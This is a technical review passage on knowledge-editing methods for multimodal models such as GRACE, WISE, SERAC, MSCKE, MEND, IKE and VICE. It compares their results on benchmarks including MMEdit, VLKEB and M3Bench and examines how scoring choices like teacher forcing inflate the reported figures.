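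### GRACE, WISE and adapters

GRACE stores activations, the vectors that pass between a model's layers. For each edit, it records the activation $k$ that the edited question produces at a chosen layer and learns a replacement output $v$ that leads to the new answer. When a later question produces an activation $h$ at the same layer, GRACE checks whether it lies within a radius $\varepsilon$ of $k$:

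$$\text{output} = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } \|h - k\| \le \varepsilon \\ \text{layer}(h) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Activations in the language backbone depend on both the picture and the words, so GRACE can treat the photos of Messi and Williams differently. But the radius is hard to set. If it is too small, a reworded question or a second photo of Messi falls outside it.

WISE keeps the original weights and edits a side copy of some of them. A routing rule then sends each input through one set or the other. Nikandrou and colleagues tested two versions. WISE-T learns its routing from unrelated text questions, and WISE-V learns it from unrelated questions about images. Their results for 871 single edits to the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, in percent, show how differently these editors fail:

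| Editor | Reliability | Text generality | Image generality | Text locality | Image locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IKE | 99.7 | 98.9 | 99.8 | 23.4 | 31.7 |
| GRACE | 99.5 | 2.4 | 4.6 | 93.0 | 97.4 |
| WISE-T | 100.0 | 97.7 | 98.1 | 93.0 | 38.4 |
| WISE-V | 83.8 | 85.5 | 79.6 | 92.9 | 72.9 |
| MEND | 92.3 | 88.1 | 85.9 | 86.1 | 82.3 |

GRACE did little more than memorise the edited input. Its text locality of 93.0% is probably the highest score possible, since fine-tuning the connector gave the same figure and cannot affect text-only questions. Training WISE's router on images nearly doubled its image locality but lowered its reliability by 16 points. On Gemma 3, image locality rose only from 44.0% to 51.1%, and reliability hardly changed.

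Adapters are small trainable parts that researchers attach to a frozen model. T-Patcher and CaliNET, both built for text-only models, add neurons to a feed-forward layer. In the notation of the feed-forward formula $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h)$, one extra neuron adds the term

$$v\,\sigma(k \cdot h + b)$$

to the layer's output. If $\sigma$ is zero for negative inputs, the neuron does nothing until $k \cdot h$ exceeds $-b$. The bias $b$ therefore plays much the same role as GRACE's radius.

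Another common design, the low-rank adapter, adds the product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix, giving $W + BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, the adapter has 65,536 numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in $W$. This has exactly the same effect as adding $BA$ to the weights, so without routing, an adapter can disturb unrelated answers just as a weight edit can. LiveEdit, an editor for long series of edits, selects among many such adapters for each input.

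### Bringing the picture into the scope decision

The obvious remedy for SERAC's failure is to give the classifier the picture. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-Oriented Fine-Grained Knowledge Editing for MultiModal Large Language Models*, did so in an editor they named MSCKE. Its classifier uses CLIP, a pretrained model that maps images and text into one vector space. It combines each picture with its text into a single vector and compares the vector for the stored edit with the one for the new question:

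$$z_e = \mathrm{Fusion}(i_e;\, x_e, y_e'), \qquad z = \mathrm{Fusion}(i;\, x), \qquad \rho = \mathrm{Sim}(z_e, z)$$

The fusion step uses attention to extract the parts of the picture relevant to the words. The photos of Messi and Williams now produce different vectors even though the question is the same. If $\rho$ is at least 0.5, a counterfactual model answers, and it receives the picture too.

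Zeng and colleagues also built a benchmark, FGVEdit, from pictures that each come with several questions. Suppose an edit corrects "birds" to "kites" in a picture of a beach. The answer to "What is in the sky?" should change, but the answer to "How many people are on the sand?" should not. To sort the questions, they asked GPT-4o-mini whether a change in the edited answer would affect each of the others, once with the picture and once from the text alone. They favoured questions that the text alone could not settle. The benchmark has 11,112 samples, and its main measure is specificity:

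$$M_{\text{spec}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(M_{\text{in}} + M_{\text{out}})$$

$M_{\text{in}}$ is the share of in-scope questions that get the correct new answer, and $M_{\text{out}}$ is the share of out-of-scope questions whose answer stays the same.

Specificity rose from 31.92% with SERAC to 61.60% with MSCKE on BLIP-2, and from 37.85% to 57.20% on MiniGPT-4. Zeng and colleagues found that SERAC's classifier labelled most of the picture questions as in scope.

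An unedited model keeps all its out-of-scope answers, so it has an $M_{\text{out}}$ of 100% and a specificity of at least 50%. By this measure, SERAC, IKE and fine-tuning were all worse than no edit, and MSCKE was only modestly better. MEND, which uses no classifier, scored higher than MSCKE, at 65.85% and 67.39%. The best results, 68.38% and 71.98%, came from a hybrid that uses MSCKE's classifier to determine when to apply a MEND edit.

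FGVEdit varies the question about a single picture, so it doesn't cover the Messi and Williams example, in which the same question is asked about two pictures. Gu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on that case in *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models*. They ran MSCKE on Huang and colleagues' benchmark and measured image locality of 99.44% on Gemma 3 and 98.87% on InternVL3.5. Image generality stayed above 94%, so the classifier still accepted new pictures of the edited entity. SERAC's figures come from older models, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

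MSCKE's classifier might be able to link a text edit to a picture. It accepts text-only edits if the image input is left empty, and CLIP's shared space could in principle place a novel's title near its cover. Zeng and colleagues tested the classifier on text-only inputs and on inputs with pictures, but they report no test that pairs a text edit with a picture question.

Gu and colleagues also compared MSCKE with two newer editors. VisEdit (2025) changes the intermediate representations of the visual tokens that matter for the question. Their own editor, LDKE, edits weights much as MEND does, but selects the layers separately for each edit and uses the edited weights only for questions that pass a similarity test. The table shows $M_{\text{in}}$ and then $M_{\text{out}}$ on FGVEdit, in percent:

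| Editor | BLIP-2 | Gemma 3 | InternVL3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 59.0 / 71.6 | 47.0 / 62.8 | 70.9 / 19.8 |
| MSCKE | 53.7 / 69.5 | 51.0 / 16.3 | 69.0 / 12.1 |
| VisEdit | 53.9 / 47.8 | 51.1 / 43.3 | 64.4 / 16.3 |
| LDKE | 61.1 / 86.2 | 53.2 / 65.2 | 73.3 / 23.5 |

LDKE did best throughout, although its average on InternVL3.5 is only 48.4%, below the 50% that an unedited model is certain to reach. For BLIP-2, LDKE's $M_{\text{out}}$ is 88.18% in the paper's text but 86.18% in its results table. MSCKE did badly on the newer models. Its reliability on Gemma 3 was only 52%, but it reached 95.32% with Gemma 3 on the other benchmark, so a mismatch with that model cannot be the whole explanation. Three of LDKE's authors had also worked on MSCKE, so they knew the older editor well, but this is still one group's comparison of its own methods.

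LDKE's similarity test compares hidden states at the last token of the question. On BLIP-2, the raw hidden states distinguished poorly between related and unrelated questions. Average cosine similarity to the edit was 0.75 for related questions about the same picture and 0.68 for unrelated ones, both above the threshold of 0.5. After Gu and colleagues trained a small network to separate the two groups, the averages were 0.70 and 0.30.

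### Inside or outside the weights

Editing a model's weights doesn't slow it down or increase its memory use. On BLIP-2, Zeng and colleagues timed MSCKE's classifier at 36 milliseconds, the original model at 121 and the counterfactual model at 85. An out-of-scope question therefore takes 157 milliseconds instead of 121, while an in-scope question takes about as long as before. The classifier and counterfactual model raise memory use from 9.1 to about 13.9 gigabytes. Each additional edit takes little memory, around 3 kilobytes in SERAC's original tests. IKE needs no counterfactual model, but the original model has to process the demonstrations again with every question, and Gu and colleagues used 32 of them.

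External storage makes edits easy to undo. If we delete an entry from SERAC's memory, the system behaves as though we had never made that edit. We could also save a ROME update and subtract it later, but ROME would have computed any subsequent edits from the altered weights, so the result would differ from a model that never had the first edit. But external storage leaves the old fact in the original weights, so anyone who runs the model without the memory will get the old answer. This matters if the edit was meant to remove private information.

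SERAC and IKE can also edit models whose weights are not available. Using SERAC requires knowing only how the original model splits text into tokens, and using IKE requires only access to the prompt. MEND, ROME, GRACE, WISE and adapters all require access to the model's internals. SERAC must be trained on sample edits, but the networks it adds can work with more than one model. When Zeng and colleagues moved a classifier trained with BLIP-2 to MiniGPT-4, its specificity was 57.09%, compared with 57.20% for one trained for MiniGPT-4.

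Editors that store facts outside the weights mostly do better at further reasoning than weight editors, even though a fact in the weights is available whenever the model needs it. IKE had the highest portability on four of Huang and colleagues' five models. It puts the fact in the prompt, where the model can reason from it, whereas the weight editors fit one question and its answer. In Nikandrou and colleagues' tests, IKE was again the best at questions that combine a picture with background knowledge, but it answered only 17% to 28% of them correctly. LDKE narrowly beat IKE on portability in both models Gu and colleagues tested.

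SERAC has a weakness here because it retrieves only one edit at a time. Huang and colleagues edited a picture's identity and then added the fact that the portability question depended on, such as where Ronaldo plays. SERAC's scores rose on all five models. But in some cases it had retrieved only the added fact, which already contained the answer (a "cheat sheet", as they put it), and had not used the edit to the picture.

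Mitchell and colleagues favor external storage mainly because an editor has to determine both when to change an answer and what to change it to, and they argue that using a separate network for each task reduces interference between them. A drawback is that the classifier makes an all-or-nothing decision. A question that scores 0.49, just below the threshold, gets no benefit from the edit, while a weight edit affects related questions by degrees, depending on how similar their internal representations are to that of the edited question. The hybrid of MSCKE and MEND had higher specificity than either editor alone on both models, which suggests that a classifier that uses the image is helpful even when the new fact is stored in the weights.

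## How MMEdit and VLKEB test an edit, and how single edits score

Cheng and colleagues built MMEdit in 2023, and Huang and colleagues built VLKEB a year later. Researchers still use both to compare new editors. The edits in MMEdit correct mistakes that a model actually made, while those in VLKEB teach models false identities for the people, places and things in photographs.

### MMEdit

MMEdit has two tasks. In E-VQA, the model answers a short question about a picture, and in E-IC it writes a caption. Cheng and colleagues started from VQAv2 and COCO Caption, standard datasets of photographs with questions and captions, and selected entries on which BLIP-2 had done badly. They used the dataset's own answer or caption as the output the edit should produce. E-VQA has 6,346 edits for training editors such as MEND and SERAC and 2,093 for testing them. E-IC has 2,849 for training and 1,000 for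 testing.

MMEdit tests text generality with questions reworded by ChatGLM, a language model. ChatGLM did badly with the very short caption prompts, so MMEdit uses 20 handwritten templates for those. For image generality, it tests the model on pictures that Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated from the COCO caption of each photograph.

The generated pictures are a weak point because they are made from captions, which leave out most of what a photograph shows. Suppose an edit corrects a model's count of the skyscrapers in a photograph whose caption mentions only a city skyline. The generated picture may show a different number, and a model that counts them correctly will fail the test. Huang and colleagues found factual flaws in some of these pictures, which was one of their reasons for building a new benchmark.

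The locality questions are 4,289 text questions from Natural Questions, a general trivia dataset, and 5,046 picture questions from OK-VQA, which require some outside knowledge. These questions have no particular connection to the edits, so the test should be fairly easy. But fine-tuning the last language layer of BLIP-2 on E-VQA preserved only 3.06% of the picture answers, while MEND preserved 96.65%.

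MMEdit's edits correct the mistakes of a 2023 model. A newer model may already give some of the "new" answers before any edit, which would raise its reliability score regardless of whether the edits worked. Nikandrou and colleagues avoid this by selecting only concepts that the model they are editing fails to recognise, and Huang and colleagues avoid it by using false answers.

### VLKEB

Each edit in VLKEB is a binding edit, which is meant to make the model identify a photo of one entity, $e$, as another, $e'$. Huang and colleagues took the photos from MMKG, a knowledge graph that links entities to pictures. They matched each entity with one that shares many of its relations, so that the false identity is of the right kind. For example, the new answer for a photo of the city of Wichita Falls is Fort Smith. The benchmark has 8,174 edits, 5,000 for training and 3,174 for testing.

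Every test picture is a real photograph. Huang and colleagues built the image generality pairs by using CLIP to find similar pictures of the same entity, then checking by hand that the two differed in perspective or appearance. This ensures that both pictures show the same thing, but it also favours pairs that a vision encoder represents similarly, so the scores may overstate how well an edit carries over to a randomly chosen second photo.

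GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote two questions for each entity, such as "What university is featured in the image?" and "Which educational institution is depicted in the picture?" One is used for the edit and the other tests text generality. For text locality, the benchmark uses Natural Questions, as MMEdit does. The image locality test is harder than MMEdit's because its pictures and questions resemble those used in the edits, but the pictures show entities that no edit involves.

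VLKEB also has 4,819 portability questions, which MMEdit lacks. Huang and colleagues took chains of facts about the new entity from a knowledge graph and had GPT-4 Turbo turn them into questions. One edit makes a model identify a man in a photo as the actor Andre Braugher. The one-hop question is where the person in the picture was born, and the answer should now be Chicago. The two-hop question is where the school he attended is located (Juilliard, in New York City), and the three-hop question is which time zone that city is in.

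### Single edits to LLaVA-1.5

Huang and colleagues tested the model immediately after each edit and restored the original weights before the next one. The table gives their results for LLaVA-1.5, in percent. The row for the unedited model shows its portability score and its locality, which is 100% by definition.

| Editor | Reliability | Text generality | Image generality | Text locality | Image locality | Portability |
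|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | – | – | 100 | 100 | 40.38 |
| Fine-tuning, language layers | 99.59 | 99.43 | 99.31 | 86.34 | 29.24 | 30.23 |
| Fine-tuning, connector | 99.80 | 99.12 | 97.55 | 99.99 | 18.79 | 54.43 |
| Knowledge Editor | 99.07 | 97.59 | 98.65 | 77.36 | 15.25 | 48.62 |
| MEND | 99.54 | 99.21 | 99.52 | 99.36 | 90.14 | 40.39 |
| SERAC | 99.93 | 99.78 | 99.93 | 99.98 | 1.91 | 45.03 |
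| IKE | 99.99 | 99.66 | 100.0 | 68.65 | 14.25 | 63.33 |

The editors score nearly the same in the first three columns. With only one new fact to learn or retrieve, every editor reaches at least 99% reliability and 97% generality. Results are mostly similar for the other four models, though fine-tuning the vision part of Qwen-VL lowered image generality to 62.28%.

High generality also means little without the locality score. SERAC gives the new answer for 99.93% of second photos of the edited entity, but it changes the answer for about 98% of the look-alikes too.

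The editors differ a little more on text locality, where scores range from 68.65% for IKE to nearly 100% for SERAC and connector fine-tuning. They differ most on image locality, where MEND keeps 90.14% of the answers about look-alike pictures and fine-tuning the language layers keeps 29.24%. Huang and colleagues attribute MEND's advantage over Knowledge Editor partly to its more detailed inputs, which are the activations and gradients at every token.

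The right baseline for portability is the unedited LLaVA, which scores 40.38%. IKE scores highest at 63.33%, about 23 points above the baseline. MEND scores 40.39%, 0.01 points above it, so MEND taught the model to say "Andre Braugher" without making it better at questions about where the man in the picture was born. Fine-tuning the language layers lowered the score by 10 points.

Fine-tuning the connector raised portability by 14 points. This may be because the edited connector represents the photo as the new entity, which lets the backbone retrieve facts it already stores about that entity. Fine-tuning the vision encoder of mPLUG-Owl2 raised portability more, from 44.25% to 74.09%, but edits to the vision part of BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4 and Qwen-VL gave no real improvement.

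The second edit that helped SERAC also helped the editors that change the model's weights. When Huang and colleagues taught LLaVA the missing fact, such as Braugher's birthplace, portability rose to 70.73% for MEND and 74.79% for fine-tuning the language layers. The models may not have known these facts before, in which case the original test was unfair. But the second edit also trains the model to produce the exact answer the test requires, so the rise isn't good evidence that the model combined the two facts.

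VLKEB reports that portability falls as the number of hops grows. For IKE on LLaVA, it falls from 63.33% with one hop to 53.71% with four. But the unedited BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4 and Qwen-VL all score higher on four-hop questions than on one-hop questions, with Qwen-VL rising from 34.32% to 42.50%. It would be odd if these models reasoned better over longer chains, especially without the edit on which the answer depends. A likelier explanation is that long chains often end in something easy to guess, such as "English language" or "Eastern Time Zone", and that the scoring gives credit for parts of these answers.

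### Partial credit and supplied tokens

Cheng and colleagues report exact match and token accuracy side by side, and the two can differ enormously:

| Model and editor | Task | Exact match (%) | Token accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2, MEND | Questions | 98.51 | 99.40 |
| BLIP-2, MEND | Captions | 80.00 | 96.11 |
| BLIP-2, Knowledge Editor | Captions | 0.30 | 50.52 |
| MiniGPT-4, last layer fine-tuned | Questions | 0.10 | 70.08 |
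| MiniGPT-4, no edit | Captions | 0.00 | 31.25 |

MEND's reliability is 99.4% when it edits BLIP-2's language part and 65.2% when it edits the vision part. The 99.4% is a token accuracy, but MEND's exact match there is nearly as high. After fine-tuning, MiniGPT-4 got 70% of the tokens right but produced the whole answer in only about two of the 2,093 test edits. For captions, even the unedited MiniGPT-4 gets 31% of the tokens right, because two captions of the same photo share many words.

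Token accuracy becomes more generous still when the scorer supplies the correct preceding tokens, a procedure known as teacher forcing. As *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains, the scorer appends the reference answer to the question and runs the model once to get a prediction at every position. If $y^*$ is the reference answer and $x$ the whole input, the prediction at position $j$ is

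$$\hat y_j = \arg\max_{v}\; p_{\theta'}(v \mid x,\, y^*_{<j})$$

In free generation, the model has to continue from its own earlier tokens:

$$\hat y_j = \arg\max_{v}\; p_{\theta'}(v \mid x,\, \hat y_{<j})$$

Suppose an edit should make a model answer "William Gibson", where each name is one token, but the edit fails and the model still answers "John Fowles". In free generation, this scores zero. Under teacher forcing, the model's first prediction, "John", is also wrong, but the scorer then supplies "William" as the first token. If the model now predicts "Gibson", the failed edit scores 50%. Similarly, if the target is "New York City", a model that would have generated a different answer may still predict "York" after "New" and "City" after "York".

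Teacher forcing probably accounts for much of the 40.38% that LLaVA scores on portability before any edit. Huang and colleagues explain that an unedited model can predict some of the answer correctly from the text in a forward pass, which is consistent with teacher forcing. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) says the procedure is still widespread in tests of knowledge editing and inflates the results.

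However, teacher forcing makes no difference if an answer counts only when every token is right and the model always picks its most likely token. If all the teacher-forced predictions are right, free generation starts with the same token, so the second prediction has the same input in both cases, and so on to the end of the answer. When the model picks tokens this way, the two scores can differ only if the scoring gives partial credit or takes into account what the model writes after the last token of the reference answer.

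### What free generation changes

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured these effects on text-only models. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 ordinary trivia questions, and used editors to correct the answers each model got wrong. Under the usual scoring, single edits averaged 95.6% reliability across three models and up to six editors. The average was 38.9% when the models received a normal task instruction with the question, generated freely and stopped on their own, and another language model judged the answers.

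They then changed one setting at a time on Llama-3-8B, with 3,000 of the questions. Here the edited model receives only the question, and the figures are reliability in percent:

| Scoring | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing, token accuracy | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Free generation cut to the reference length, token accuracy | 100.0 | 96.7 | 92.9 | 99.6 | 76.5 |
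| The same output, judged right or wrong by GPT-4o-mini | 100.0 | 95.4 | 88.6 | 99.2 | 70.0 |
| Free generation until the model stops, judged by GPT-4o-mini | 20.2 | 47.8 | 46.1 | 30.1 | 4.6 |

Most editors lose less than 4 points when the test switches from teacher forcing to free generation, although WISE loses 14. Scores collapse in the last row, where the model may keep writing after the answer. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model gave the right name, then kept repeating it. Another correctly said that April Fools' Day ends at noon on April 1st, then added "on April 2nd".

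How serious this is depends on what we want from an edit. A model that gives the right name but fails to stop has arguably learned the fact, though it would still be annoying to use. Adding a task instruction raised fine-tuning's score from 20.2% to 52.8% in the hardest setting. The same instruction reduced GRACE's score to zero, presumably because the extra words push the activation outside GRACE's radius.

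The 38.9% figure may not apply to every editor. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* points out that the answers in most editing datasets have fewer than five tokens, while evaluation templates often let a model write up to 512, which leaves room for extra text to spoil a correct answer. *KLOD* (2026) describes a free-generation test on 500 facts after 3,000 edits to a Llama 3 model. With several editors, the model still gave the exact new answer at least 99.6% of the time, but exact match on reworded questions fell to between 48% and 62%. The paper's main conclusions were the same as under teacher forcing.

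For vision-language models, the best evidence comes from *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which uses free generation for all its tests. It compares a new editor, DECODE, with older ones on data adapted from another benchmark, MMKE-Bench. When LLaVA received both the entity's picture and its name, fine-tuning produced exactly the new answer in 99.98% of cases and SERAC in 99.58%. Free generation therefore doesn't always expose a hidden failure, at least for the edited question itself.

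In the same test, IKE scored 13.11% by exact match and 73.78% by a looser rule, which Fu and colleagues call "sub-string match" in one place and "semantic match" in another. So most of the time, the model probably gave the new answer in different words or as part of a longer sentence. On VLKEB, which Huang and colleagues scored their own way, IKE had a reliability of 99.99% with the same version of LLaVA. The two datasets differ, but a gap this wide shows that a reliability score is hard to interpret unless you know the scoring rule.

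### The benchmarks in 2026

Both benchmarks are old by the field's standards, and so are many of the models that researchers edit with them. *ROSE* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses both benchmarks with two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and Qwen2-VL. Its main comparison covers two kinds of fine-tuning, MEND, SERAC and four editors meant for long series of edits: LEMoE, RECIPE, LiveEdit and ROSE itself. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) introduces an editor called VICE and compares it on both benchmarks with fine-tuning, T-Patcher, MEND, SERAC and LiveEdit.

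Some tests use newer models. *Multimodal Knowledge Edit-Scoped Generalization for Online Recursive MLLM Editing* (2026) applies the editors ScopeEdit and M-ORE to Qwen2-VL and Qwen3-VL, using captions from MMEdit. Gu and colleagues used VLKEB with Gemma 3 and InternVL3.5.

Scores for the same editor and benchmark can differ greatly from one paper to another. These are the VLKEB results for one edit to LLaVA-1.5 7B, in percent, as two papers report them:

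| Editor | Measure | Huang and colleagues | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, language part | Reliability | 99.59 | 94.29 |
| Fine-tuning, language part | Image locality | 29.24 | 91.37 |
| SERAC | Text locality | 99.98 | 66.68 |
| SERAC | Image locality | 1.91 | 14.20 |
| MEND | Image locality | 90.14 | 90.13 |

Song and colleagues took the figures for these older editors from the paper that introduced LiveEdit. They label the fine-tuning method FT-L, where the L seems to stand for the language part of the model. MEND's image locality is almost identical in the two sources, so the pictures and questions probably didn't cause the 62-point difference for fine-tuning. Gentler fine-tuning, with fewer or smaller steps, would explain both the lower reliability and the much higher locality.

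Fine-tuning results also vary between the two original benchmarks. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned the 31st language layer of BLIP-2 and got a token accuracy of 57.97% on E-VQA. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the same layer of the same model with a different optimiser and a learning rate 20 times as high, and reached 99.75% on VLKEB. The edits also differed, so the settings may not be the only cause. But when a paper reports that a new editor beats fine-tuning, the margin depends partly on the fine-tuning settings.

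## Whether an edit survives a reworded question or a different picture

Every editor that Huang and colleagues tested on LLaVA-1.5 scored at least 97% for generality, but the reworded questions and second photographs in their tests closely resemble the ones used to make the edit. An edit could pass both tests and still fail on inputs that differ more.

Suppose we edit a model to identify Messi as Ronaldo, using a photograph of him on a football pitch. The edit may turn out to depend on something narrower than Messi's appearance:

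| The edit depends on | What goes wrong | Test that can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The wording | The model answers "Ronaldo" to "Who is the person in the picture?" but "Messi" to "Which footballer is this?" | Keep the picture and reword the question |
| The exact picture | The model still answers "Messi" for other photographs of him | Keep the question and show another picture of him |
| Incidental parts of the picture | The model answers "Ronaldo" when Messi is on a pitch but "Messi" when he is in a restaurant | Show him in different surroundings and score each kind separately |

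An ordinary image generality score can stay high even when the model's answer depends on the pitch, if most of the second photographs also show one. The score can also be high for a model that answers "Ronaldo" whatever the picture shows, so detecting that problem requires a test of image locality.

### Separating the bird from the background

*Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* introduces WATERBIRD-EDIT, a test set that separates the subject of a picture from its surroundings. It uses photographs from CUB-200-2011, a standard collection covering 200 bird species. The question is always "What type of bird is in the image? Choose from: land, water," and the right answer depends only on the species. A 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA labelled each background according to whether it showed any water.

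The researchers chose photographs that LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 had misclassified and made 500 edits in a row to correct the answers. They then tested each edit on another photograph of the same species. The table shows the share of right answers, in percent, by type of bird and background:

| Editor | Water bird, water | Water bird, land | Land bird, water | Land bird, land | All | All, background removed |
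|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 60.9 | 80.6 | 98.5 | 94.3 | 85.2 | 87.8 |
| LiveEdit | 84.3 | 84.9 | 67.7 | 96.2 | 83.8 | 92.4 |
| VICE | 88.7 | 94.6 | 96.2 | 93.7 | 93.4 | 89.0 |

Fine-tuning and LiveEdit have similar averages, but each does much worse on its worst group. The researchers measure this performance gap by subtracting the worst group's score from the overall score. The gap is 24.3 points for fine-tuning, 16.1 for LiveEdit and 4.7 for VICE, the paper's own editor.

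They also measured how strongly the model leaned towards one answer, using its raw scores $s$ for the two words:

$$p_{\text{water}} = \frac{e^{s_{\text{water}}}}{e^{s_{\text{water}}} + e^{s_{\text{land}}}}$$

For water birds, the average $p_{\text{water}}$ after fine-tuning differed by 0.19 between the two backgrounds. For land birds after LiveEdit, it differed by 0.16.

LiveEdit did poorly on land birds with water behind them, as we would expect, since the background suggests the wrong answer. Fine-tuning did worst on water birds with water behind them, even though the background suggests the right answer. This is probably because the photographs used for editing were only those the models had got wrong, so 107 of the 125 with water in the background show land birds. Fine-tuning on them could easily teach a model that water in the background means "land".

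The second photograph shows a different bird in a different pose, as well as a different background, and the species photographed on water may differ from those photographed on land. Removing the background is a cleaner test because the bird stays the same. When the researchers did this, LiveEdit gained 8.6 points and fine-tuning gained 2.6, while VICE lost 4.4 and fell below LiveEdit. The researchers interpret the lack of a gain as a sign that backgrounds interfere less with VICE. But the loss also suggests that the background had been helping VICE somewhat, or that VICE works poorly on cut-out birds.

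Some of the habitat labels are doubtful. The list counts the Eastern Towhee and the Western Meadowlark as water birds, though they live in scrub and grassland. A model that correctly answers "land" for a meadowlark in a field would be marked wrong, and the edit would teach it the wrong answer. The paper also gives no scores for the unedited model on the second photographs, so we can't tell how much of the sensitivity to backgrounds came from the edits.

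### How VICE works

VICE (Visual In-Context Editing) extends IKE, which edits by putting the new fact in the prompt. When VICE stores an edit, an unedited vision-language model first writes a short summary of the picture. The summary describes the evidence relevant to the question, lists possible distractors and contrasts the two. For a picture of a gull on a beach, it might describe the bill and webbed feet, and name the sand as a distractor.

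VICE then retrieves demonstrations, as IKE does, each with its own summary. Some show the model giving the new answer to the edited question, to a reworded version, or to the question with a different picture. Others show the model keeping its original answer to an unrelated question.

To decide whether an edit applies, VICE compares the user's picture and question with every stored edit. It does this with CLIP, much as MSCKE does, and a small trained network on top. If the similarity to the closest edit reaches a threshold of 0.65, VICE adds that edit, its summary and the demonstrations to the prompt. Results for pictures depend heavily on the threshold. On MMEdit's questions, lowering it to 0.50 raised image generality from 96.9% to 98.4% but cut image locality from 97.2% to 75.0%. Raising it to 0.85 cut image generality to 65.3%.

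The bird test probably favours this design. The researchers train VICE's small network on each dataset's own training edits, and WATERBIRD-EDIT's 636 training edits each come with a second photograph of the same species. The network could learn from these pairs to match birds across backgrounds before the test began. Every stored edit also answers the same question with one of two words, so VICE can retrieve an edit for the wrong bird and still give the right answer if both birds have the same habitat.

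The summaries may not be what reduced the effect of the background. Removing them lowered VICE's image generality on MMEdit's questions from 97% to 80%, but it lowered text generality more, from 88% to 46%, even though rewording a question leaves the picture unchanged. The researchers did not repeat this comparison on the birds.

VICE handles new pictures better than reworded questions. For single edits to LLaVA on the same questions, it scored 97.6% on new pictures, against 88.0% for LiveEdit, but only 87.3% on reworded questions, against LiveEdit's 94.5%. VICE's threshold let through 98.0% of the reworded questions, so in most of the failures the model had a stored edit in its prompt and still didn't give the new answer.

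### Other patients and other scanners

Medical images are a harder test of generality, because the same disease can look different in another patient or on another type of scan. In *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models*, Zhu, Wu and Shen (2026) built M3Bench from four public datasets. It has 16,276 questions about 1,398 images, mostly X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans.

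The text generality test keeps the image but rewords the question as a paraphrase, with synonyms or abbreviations, in a different question form, or in the clipped style of a clinical note. The image generality test asks the edited question about other images with the same finding, such as another patient's scan. Another test changes the type of scan, for instance from CT to X-ray. Zhu and colleagues say this test also covers changes of scanner, view and protocol, but all 113 of its edits are paired with images from a different type of scan.

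They score generality by the share of wrong answers that an edit repairs. If $c_{\text{pre}}$ and $c_{\text{post}}$ equal 1 when the model is right before and after the edit, and 0 otherwise, the score is

$$\text{Fix} = \frac{\sum (1 - c_{\text{pre}})\,c_{\text{post}}}{\sum (1 - c_{\text{pre}})}$$

Suppose a model answers six of ten reworded questions correctly before an edit, and the same six plus two more afterwards. Its accuracy is now 80%, but the edit corrected only two of the four wrong answers, so the edit scores 50% when only those four questions are counted.

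One result doesn't fit this definition. In a test of different settings for one editor, the editor applied none of its stored edits on LLaVA-Med's image generality questions, yet the score was 37%. Without an edit, no wrong answer should have changed, so this score, at least, seems to include answers that were already right before editing.

Zhu and colleagues compared MEND, GRACE, BalancEdit and LoRA, using free generation throughout. BalancEdit works like GRACE but sets a separate radius for each edit, based on the distances to a reworded question and to a black image. LoRA trains low-rank adapters in all the feed-forward layers of the language backbone. The first four models in the table are medical and the last two are general. Each cell gives the score after a single edit for reworded questions, for new images with the same finding, and for a different type of scan, in percent:

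| Model | MEND | GRACE | BalancEdit | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med 7B | 33 / 29 / 5 | 47 / 68 / 1 | 71 / 82 / 5 | 73 / 98 / 22 |
| BioMed-Qwen2-VL 2B | 43 / 31 / 9 | 17 / 73 / 5 | 79 / 77 / 22 | 79 / 100 / 41 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision 7B | 38 / 46 / 11 | 24 / 68 / 11 | 52 / 73 / 13 | 73 / 95 / 27 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision 34B | 51 / 35 / 12 | 19 / 63 / 8 | 57 / 76 / 11 | 67 / 88 / 15 |
| Janus-Pro 7B | 37 / 72 / 11 | 49 / 50 / 22 | 81 / 78 / 23 | 81 / 98 / 37 |
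| Qwen3.5 2B | 32 / 55 / 17 | 43 / 91 / 28 | 68 / 75 / 25 | 81 / 94 / 39 |

LoRA has or ties for the best score on every test. Its edits survived a new image more often than a reworded question on all six models, which suggests they depend heavily on the wording. The image locality test supports this. When Zhu and colleagues asked the edited question about unrelated images, LLaVA-Med kept only 40% of its right answers and Janus-Pro only 17%. Some of LoRA's success on new images therefore probably comes from giving the new answer regardless of the image.

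GRACE's scores on new images seem surprisingly high compared with the 4.6% that Nikandrou and colleagues measured. The difference may come from the radius, which Zhu and colleagues initially set to a cosine distance of 1, the distance between two vectors at right angles. They also found that a model's internal vectors for different medical questions point in similar directions, with an average cosine of about 0.8, so a radius that wide would include nearly all of them.

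No editor repaired more than 41% of the wrong answers on a different type of scan. This is a hard test because each edit is trained on only one image. A CT scan and an X-ray of the same disease may look very different, and an edit that corrects one may contain no information about how to read the other.

Scores were also mostly low when the finding appeared alongside others. With BalancEdit, for example, a model learned to identify a single brain lesion, but the edit failed on an image from the same patient that included a second lesion. LoRA did best on this test, correcting 28% to 88% of wrong answers after single edits. Brain edema accounts for 660 of the test's 1,000 edits, so the scores may not represent other diseases well.

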